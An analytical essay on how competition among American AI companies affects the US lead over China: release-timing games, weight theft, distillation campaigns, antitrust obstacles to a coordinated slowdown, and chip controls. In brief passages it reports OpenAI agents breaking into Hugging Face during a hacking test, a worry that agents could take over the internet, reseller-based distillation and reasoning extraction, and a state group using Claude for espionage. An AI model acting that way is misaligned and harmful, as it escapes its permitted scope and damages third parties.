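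The three states differ much less in their power to withhold weights. All three can forbid companies on their territory to send unpublished weights to a rival, or can pass a law that does so, and none can recall weights that are already public. They differ more when the capability lies in what researchers know. Beijing can stop researchers from leaving the country, while American and British researchers can usually leave to work abroad.

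A government's power to transfer a model depends more on where the weights are and whether they are still secret. The Chinese government could probably make a Chinese company hand over a copy of an unpublished model, then give that copy to another government. The British government could pass a law demanding Gemini's weights, but it would have nothing to transfer if Google kept them outside Britain. Chinese companies have already published many of the models their government might want to trade, so a foreign government can download Kimi K3, for example, without China's permission.

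## Why rivalry gives companies reason to release early and protect less

The leading American developers usually sell access to a new model soon after finishing it. Each release gives foreign developers a stronger model to distill from and shows them what their own models have to match. A company could delay this by withholding its model for a few months, but it might lose customers to a competitor that didn't wait.

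### Two companies with a model ready to release

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model and must decide whether to release it now or hold it back. A company that releases takes 10 from the other by winning its customers. Each release also helps foreign developers catch up, so A and B each lose 3 and the state loses 10.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A 0, B 0, state 0 | A −13, B +7, state −10 |
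| **A releases** | A +7, B −13, state −10 | A −6, B −6, state −20 |

If B waits, A gains 7 by releasing and nothing by waiting. If B releases, A loses 6 by releasing and 13 by waiting. A is therefore 7 better off releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release, each company loses 6, and the state loses 20. If both had waited, neither they nor the state would have lost anything.

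Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. In July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and staff at several developers signed a statement saying that every company and every country was under pressure not to slow down alone, The Decoder reported.

A sole company has no competitor's customers to win. If releasing a model would bring it no new customers, only the cost of 3, it withholds the model and the state loses nothing. But a better model usually attracts some people who weren't using AI before. If these new customers are worth 5, the company gains 2 by releasing, so it releases and the state loses 10. Some leakage would therefore continue even in a country with only one developer.

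This result depends on how much the sole company has to lose. If it had taken over all of A's and B's customers, it would lose 6 from foreign catch-up and would still withhold.

Rivalry also makes it more expensive for the state to dissuade the companies from releasing. Counting the business from new customers, each of two rivals gains 12 by releasing, whatever the other does. Charging 10 per release, which equals the state's loss, would stop the sole company but not the rivals.

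The game predicts more releases than happen. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners before the public could use it. Altman said OpenAI had to pause training because its agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July during a hacking test. Companies worry about lawsuits and their reputations as well as customers. But models seldom lead for long, so a company that waits three months may no longer have the best model.

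### More companies to steal from

A foreign intelligence service that wants American model weights can choose which company to attack. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. With three companies, the chance that all of them keep their weights is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance that at least one loses them is about 27%. With five companies, that chance rises to about 41%. To bring it back down to 10%, each of the five would have to cut its own risk to about 2%.

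If the companies' models are about equally good, a theft from any one company erases most of the country's lead. If the models differ in quality, the thief has to pick the right company, because a theft from the fifth-best developer may do little harm.

The thefts might not be independent either. Several developers rent servers from the same cloud companies, so one flaw could expose them all at once. If each company's risk is held fixed, this overlap lowers the chance that at least one loses its weights. A sole developer's risk also might not stay at 10%, since spies would concentrate on it.

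### What a company in a race spends on safety

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI first. Each team has a capability level, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A safety level of 0.8 means an 80% chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the rules, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

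The teams also want different things. Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team wins safely, it values that result at 1 minus the "enmity" between them. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team is 0.3 ahead of the next, and the enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.4. That is worth 0.4 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only (1 − 0.6) × 0.7, or 0.28, so it cuts its precautions and overtakes the leader. If the leader chooses 0.5, the second team can win only by going below 0.2, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as 0.5, its lead divided by the enmity, without being overtaken.

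Adding teams makes this worse, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 23% with two teams, 32% with three and 45% with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams also increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than precautions in deciding who wins.

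The model also applies to security, because strict security slows research. A leading company loses first place if security delays it by more than its lead over the next company, and that lead is often short. Google passed the level of Kimi K2.6 23 days before OpenAI did, so if a security program had delayed Google's work by a month, OpenAI would have passed that level first.

Enmity between the American companies is probably less than 1, since some of them own parts of others. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and would benefit somewhat if Anthropic won.

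But a company has less reason to prevent theft than the teams in the model have to prevent disaster, because a disaster ruins the winner too, while most of the harm from theft may fall on other people. Suppose that in a theft the company loses 3, its competitor 3 and the state 10. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% is worth 0.8 to all three together but only 0.15 to the company. If the security costs 0.2, the company won't buy it. A company with no competitors could make the same choice, so rivalry isn't the only cause of weak security, but it adds to the problem by giving a company more to lose from delay.

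Competition can also improve security, since companies have to keep their methods from one another. The same protections will hinder a foreign spy, but they may be too weak against a state because they were built to stop competitors, who risk a lawsuit if they steal.

### How rivalry can lengthen a country's lead

One argument for competition is that it speeds up research. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British listed companies' patents with the amount of competition in their industries between 1973 and 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue that companies of similar ability innovate to get ahead of one another, while a company far behind may give up if competition would leave it too little profit from catching up.

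Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis with American companies and instead found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. Both studies use patents to measure innovation, and patents are a poor guide to progress in an industry that keeps its best methods secret. Still, the leading AI companies are closely matched, which is when Aghion and colleagues would expect competition to increase innovation most. Competition usually leaves companies less profit to spend on research, but this has mattered less in AI because investors have been willing to fund large losses.

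A sole company might also keep good ideas from its own country. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes how AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, invented an answering machine and a speakerphone but didn't sell them because it feared they would hurt its existing business. After a 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license its patents freely, follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. But AT&T had also paid for the research at Bell Labs that produced the transistor, so the example partly supports the case for a sole company.

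AT&T's monopoly did not keep the transistor in America either. From 1952 the company licensed it for $25,000, and early buyers included a small Tokyo firm that later became Sony.

Revenue from released models also pays for the next ones. Anthropic could hardly pay for the computing it has promised to buy from Google and Amazon if it kept its best models to itself. Investors could cover the cost for a while, but they expect sales. A company that withheld a model to protect the national lead might therefore have fewer chips for extending that lead.

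Competition has also reduced what foreign developers can learn from American companies' publications. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, and anyone in the world could use it. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" as one reason. Foreign developers can now query better American models, but they are told much less about how to build one.

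Rivalry among a country's companies lengthens its lead if it speeds them up by more months than it speeds up the foreign rival. Suppose the country would lead by 7 months with a single developer. Competition gets the home companies to the same level 3 months sooner. Early releases and weaker security help the foreign rival get there 5 months sooner, but secrecy about methods delays it by 1 month, so it arrives 4 months sooner overall and the lead shrinks to 6 months. If early releases and weaker security had helped the rival by only 3 months, it would have arrived 2 months sooner overall and the lead would have grown to 8 months.

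Faster progress at home helps much less if the foreign rival mainly copies. If the rival always matches an American model 4 months after its release, and American companies release each model 1 month after finishing it, the lead is 5 months no matter how fast the Americans go. Doubling their speed would double the gap in capability, but the rival would still be 5 months behind. Holding each model back for another month would lengthen the lead to 6 months.

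Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that sacrificing safety for speed doesn't produce a lasting lead, because the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Those percentages are weak evidence, and the United States was still four or five months ahead in 2026. But he is right that companies have to keep working to maintain such a short lead. American speed probably helps somewhat, because Chinese developers do original research as well as copying, but it helps less than it would against a rival that learned nothing from American releases.

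Corrigan's worry about a "digital monoculture" suggests another limit. If five American companies train similar models in similar ways, the fifth contributes few new ideas but gives spies another target.

### Amodei's plan to slow down together

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed a way out of the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

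- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

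The plan resembles an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, whose versions range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei says the most effective method is to regulate every American frontier company, because regulation would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

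Altman agreed and said OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could hold back new capabilities from release instead. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported a version of the plan within hours.

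Musk's version fits the release game best. If all the companies held their models back, foreign developers would have less to copy and American research could continue, although the companies would lose revenue. But holding models back would do little about Amodei's main fear, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan. He thinks companies already have a strong reason to fix their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product (Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). This is a good argument about defects that hurt the buyer, but it doesn't apply to foreign catch-up, because a customer in Ohio loses nothing when a Chinese company distills the model she uses.

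Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead is doubtful unless China slows down too. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept their present pace, a lead of 4.4 months would disappear in about nine months. The more Chinese progress depends on American releases, the longer the lead would last.

### Whether the companies would keep an agreement

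In the release game, A and B would both like an agreement to withhold, but each could gain 7 by breaking it, so they would need a way to punish a company that broke it. If racing is dangerous enough to the companies themselves, they may need only a way to check on each other.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example in which two developers each choose between safe and unsafe work. If both work safely, each gets 59. If only one works unsafely, it gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster, and the safe one gets 5.4. When both work unsafely, each gets 68 if it avoids disaster.

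Suppose unsafe work has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. Against a safe competitor, an unsafe developer can expect 40% of 121.6, or about 49, so it does better by being safe, which gives it 59. Against an unsafe competitor, it can expect about 27 by being unsafe and only 5.4 by being safe. Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and this holds for any risk between about 51% and 92%. Below that range, both choose unsafe work even if they trust each other completely.

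*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds something similar when two companies can change their speed at any time. If the hazard is low, companies that are equal on safety can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At intermediate hazard levels, a race and a joint slowdown are both stable. Faster safety research makes slowing down more attractive but never rules out a race.

Amodei's evaluators would therefore be most useful if the leading companies believe they are in great danger. The legal publication Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if the others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Evaluators could verify that they had. But the harm from foreign catch-up falls mostly on the state, so a company that agrees to slow down because it fears its own models may still want to release each one as early as it can.

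### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among competitors to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they treat a few kinds, such as plain price-fixing, as automatically illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. For violating the act, a company can be fined $100 million, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A company that slows down on its own doesn't face this risk, because it has made no agreement.

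Good intentions are a weak defense against antitrust charges. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The European Union fined carmakers about $1 billion because they agreed, after working together on technology to reduce emissions, not to do better than the law required.

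Lawyers disagree about how far these examples apply to AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law already protects it. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had made their position harder by talking about slowing down. He thinks they should have agreed on safety procedures and let any delay follow from those.

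Companies have more freedom to discuss security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by federal officials that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. A company can ask officials for an opinion in advance, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months, and the models in question may be out of date by then.

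The request met strong opposition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. David Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules for everyone else. These critics have a point, because a slowdown would protect the leading companies. It would also save them some spending on chips, but the danger could still be real even if the companies benefit.

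Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

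The president already has a way to let competitors cooperate. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows companies to make "voluntary agreements" that help provide for the national defense. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to defense. Officials then work out an agreement with the companies. Before it takes effect, the attorney general must consult the head of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The agreement lasts for five years, and officials can extend it or end it early.

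A company that follows the agreement can use that as a defense in an antitrust case. Until 1975 the president could give companies complete immunity, but Congress replaced this with the weaker protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). The company must prove that it acted within the agreement's terms, and it loses the defense if its purpose was to break antitrust law. The government must also actively supervise the agreement. The defense probably doesn't cover claims under state consumer protection laws.

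The Trump administration has used section 708 of the Defense Production Act for munitions and nuclear fuel (Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*). *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, as saying the agreements would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude". Both uses were meant to increase supply, whereas a pacing agreement would restrict it. No published court decision shows how far the antitrust protection extends. But the section requires a link to defense, not an increase in production, and officials could plausibly argue that AI agents able to take over the internet threaten national defense.

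Using section 708 would give the government some power to direct the companies, because officials would have to approve the limits and supervise them. It would also make the agreement depend on a president who has been reluctant to add guardrails.

But section 708 could not make any company join. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their models, Meta could stay out and try to win their customers.

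## How capability passes from leading companies to foreign rivals

A foreign developer can train on an American model's answers as soon as the model is on sale. It can also steal files, hire staff, download published weights, and buy or rent American chips. Competition among American companies makes some of these methods easier but has little effect on others.

### Training on a competitor's answers

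Distilling a stronger model requires a large number of its answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got access through resellers. The resellers ran thousands of accounts under false pretenses and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the three companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

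Besides training on Claude's answers, the developers could use Claude to grade answers and then reward their own models for the good ones. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for such grades.

Anthropic made further accusations in June and September. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the June figures, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the September ones. Because the periods differ so much, the last column shows each total as a daily average.

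| Announced | Developer | Period | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | Unknown |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million | Unknown |
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | Unknown |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
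| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |

The exchanges attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million a day through more than 3,500 accounts, according to WDEZ, a Wisconsin radio station. That is about 850 a day per account, far more than a person would type but normal for a business whose software calls the model automatically. Anthropic therefore looks for other signs, such as hundreds of accounts sending near-identical requests about one narrow skill.

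OpenAI's accusations involve smaller numbers. In February it told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American research. On September 30 it accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly on two days in July. OpenAI did not say how many users had links to Moonshot, was unsure whether a single group was responsible, and said the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

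The US government has taken the companies' side. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named six Chinese developers in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these developers build AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' claims as "groundless and legally unsound". Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but says it objects to developers doing it covertly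 and against its terms. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the American companies have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

### How much distillation helped

The number of exchanges shows how hard someone tried to copy Claude, but not how much the copying improved their models. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how much of China's AI progress came from distillation.

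The agencies' most specific claim about a leading model is that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 (Caixin Global, *In Depth AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). But the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3: three in June, before the Commerce Department's order, and fifteen in July. Moonshot must have done most of the work on a model of K3's size by then. It could still have used Fable 5's answers at the end, when developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of good examples. The agencies described that kind of use, which can make a large difference to skills such as coding.

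The amount of copied text also suggests that Chinese developers use distillation mostly for this last stage. The agencies spoke of billions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Moonshot said it trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so copied answers could have made up only a small part of such a model's training data.

DeepSeek's R1 is a useful test because outside scientists reviewed the work. The agencies said DeepSeek had used distilled data to train it. In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it used contained some of them. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who worked at Hugging Face, could not rule out copying. But other laboratories had got good results with DeepSeek's published method, which suggested to him that the method would have worked without OpenAI's examples.

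*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one of several ways Chinese developers try to make up for a shortage of chips. That seems more accurate than calling it "the core" of their strategy, because although distillation probably saves them months on particular skills, nobody has shown that it accounts for most of their progress.

### Why competition makes distillation easier

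In the release game, each release helps foreign developers catch up. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Competition also gives foreign developers more models to copy. The agencies listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets, so a developer that loses access to one can turn to another. Each company wants to keep sign-up easy, because if it checks everyone's identity it will lose some honest customers to a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic said resellers most often exploited its programs for students, security researchers and startups.

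Companies can still do a good deal on their own to limit distillation. In October, Anthropic reported early results showing that new safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. Some customers had to change their software, and the filters blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and even if they are right, a 90% cut to the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would leave about 15 million, close to the 16 million that Anthropic complained of in February.

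Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that Chinese developers can also buy conversations that other people have had with American models. This route is harder to block because the original customer was genuine, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would see anything unusual. Their legal remedy is also weak. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that the companies lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines unlawful distillation.

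### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Theft of files is rarer, or at least public cases are. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential documents to his personal cloud account, and he took thousands of pages over about a year. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. Meanwhile he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded his own company in China.

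Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count carries up to 10. His lawyer had argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because Google let thousands of employees see them.

The jury rejected that defense, but it is a fair criticism of Google's security. Google did not detect the copying until December 2023, about 19 months after it began, a delay several times as long as the American lead over China in 2026. Even though prosecution can deter other thieves, it can't restore a lead that has already been lost.

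Ding took plans for computing systems, not model weights, and prosecutors did not show that his company had built anything important with them. Rivalry among American companies played no obvious part, since his opportunity was in China. The case mainly shows that an ordinary employee can take a lot without hacking.

### How well companies guard their weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the standard study of the theft of model weights and contains the five-level security scale that Belfield used. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. Level three should stop criminal gangs and most insiders. Level four should stop a routine operation by a leading state, and level five should stop an operation that such a state makes a top priority. They thought level five was not yet possible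 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The cheaper recommendations were to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people access them and limit how quickly data can leave the servers. The speed limit works because a model's answers are far smaller than its weights. At one byte per parameter, a thief sending out 10 megabytes a second would need a little over three days to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take almost 11 months, and the model would be out of date by then.

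Anthropic announced a limit of this kind in May 2025, as part of stronger security for its most capable models. The company aimed to stop criminals and most other attackers without a state's resources, and did not claim to protect against the most sophisticated states or insiders. These measures are progress since RAND's study, but they leave out the attackers who matter most to the national lead.

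No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that none has, because neither the thief nor the victim would want to announce it. A hacker once got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI, though not into the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of the breach only from a newspaper report 15 months later.

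Competition makes theft easier because spies have more targets and companies that slow down to improve their security are at a disadvantage. The US government has responded mainly through prosecution. On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases, including those involving misuse by foreign states, according to the National Law Review.

### Where the researchers go

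American companies have been competing fiercely for researchers and the knowledge they take with them. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. That summer, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Since 1872, California law has voided most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and since 2024 this has applied even to agreements signed in other states. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because staff carried ideas from one company to another. In London, by contrast, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year.

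Moves abroad are less common. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. But some moves have been important. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist later that year.

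China also has less need to recruit from the United States than it once did. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. EconoTimes reports that in Carnegie's sample of authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States.

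Competition among American companies both helps and hinders foreign rivals' recruiting. Each time a researcher moves between American companies, more people and companies know the same secrets, so a foreign company has more places to recruit from. But competition also gives researchers reasons to stay in the United States. A researcher who quarrels with OpenAI can join Anthropic a few miles away, and would probably earn more there than in Beijing.

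Enforcing non-compete agreements would be a poor way to protect the national lead. It would mostly stop moves within the United States, and American courts would have trouble enforcing an agreement against someone who had already moved to China. Some researchers might even find a job abroad more attractive if it was the only way to keep working in their field.

### What American companies gave away

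Freely available model weights and papers have probably helped Chinese developers more than theft has. DeepSeek said in January 2024 that much of the design of its first large model followed Llama, the family of open-weight models that Meta had been releasing since 2023. The Beijing startup 01.AI also built on Llama's design. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Llama to answer military questions. Meta replied that its license banned such uses.

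American developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, then hid the full reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, and both times gave competition as one reason. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI for six months to stop competitors from using its ideas first.

But competition can also lead companies to publish, since giving a model away can weaken the companies that sell better ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a leaked 2023 Google memo's claim that leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop others from catching up. On August 10, 2026, Meta published the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and said openly that it had used distillation to train the model.

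By then, American open-weight releases mattered less to the national lead because Chinese developers were publishing the strongest open-weight models themselves. A new American model would help them only if it was better than their own.

### Selling access, servers and chips

Companies also sell capability abroad, and their competitors' decisions affect how careful they can be. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked users in China from its API. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its service to eligible Chinese customers had not changed, so those customers went to Microsoft instead.

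A foreign government can also use a hosted model without copying it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators used Claude to do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations, and broke into a few of them.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 14, 2026) argues that Chinese developers stay close by distilling American models and by getting American chips they are not supposed to have. Chips matter more than distillation in the long run, because Chinese developers need them to train models of their own. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast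 Asian data centers. This can be legal, because American export law covers selling the chips but not renting time on them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22, would change that, but the Senate had not passed it by May 2026.

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, takes nearly the opposite view. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls "a failure" in May 2025. He argued that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market by about half and encouraged China to develop its own chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

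| | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Tighten the controls | Allow more sales, so that China keeps building on American technology |
| Smuggling | Spend more on enforcement | Said in 2025 that Anthropic was telling "tall tales" |
| Distillation | Make covert campaigns clearly illegal | Avoid sweeping restrictions on a common technique |
| Commercial interest | Chinese developers are competitors | Chinese developers are potential customers |

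Nvidia stated its position on distillation in a letter that Huang published on July 24, 2026, with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. According to Caixin Global, the companies wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying. Some of Nvidia's customers build on open-weight models, which create demand for its chips.

Anthropic and Nvidia each recommend the policy that would help their own business, but either could still be right. The Supermicro charges, if prosecutors prove them, would support Anthropic's account of smuggling. Huang is right that controls gave China another reason to develop its own chips, but the results so far have been modest. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's total output in 2026 would provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

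Anthropic's prediction about the lead is harder to accept. The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and the leakage of chips. The lead in July 2026 was 4.4 months. If American companies keep their present pace, China would have to advance at about two-thirds of that pace for the next two years to be 12 months behind, and at less than a fifth of it to be 24 months behind. A 12-month lead seems possible if chips are the main constraint, but a 24-month lead would require Chinese research to nearly stop.

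Rivalry between American AI companies has only a limited effect on chip sales to China, where Nvidia worries mostly about losing customers to Huawei. But American companies do compete for Nvidia's chips, and in 2025 Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported a bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

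### Which channels a state could narrow

Protecting model weights from theft would interfere least with competition, because companies would still compete on their models and prices. If the government required every frontier developer to meet the same security standard, none would fall behind a domestic competitor by obeying it. The standard would slow them all somewhat, so the government would have to weigh the delay against the risk of losing months of work in a single theft. It could ease the burden by helping companies vet staff and warning them about foreign operations.

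A state could also do much more about chips without merging or directing any AI companies. It could pay for more inspectors and extend its export controls to rented computing, as the House bill would. A cloud company could then turn away a Chinese customer without worrying that an American competitor would take the business, though a foreign one still might.

Distillation can be reduced but probably not stopped while companies sell access to the public. The government could make every company and reseller verify large customers, so that no company lost business by being stricter than the others. It could also make clear that companies may share information about suspicious accounts, which they already do to some extent. Neither measure would catch someone who buys old conversations from a genuine customer.

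The US government has little to gain from restricting open-weight models or job changes. A ban on new American open-weight models would hurt smaller American companies that build on them, while Chinese developers could keep using their own models. Restricting job changes would weaken the competition for staff that keeps many foreign researchers in the United States, and easier visas would probably do more to protect the lead.

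The evidence for these judgments is uneven. The conviction of Linwei Ding came from a jury that heard both sides, and RAND and Carnegie do not sell AI models. The figures on distillation come almost entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) points out that Anthropic used its February accusations to argue for chip controls. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when it accused Alibaba. The agencies' advisory is only partly independent support, because the two companies had strongly promoted the investigation behind it, according to Caixin Global. The denials come from the accused companies and their government, and Nvidia would profit from looser chip controls.

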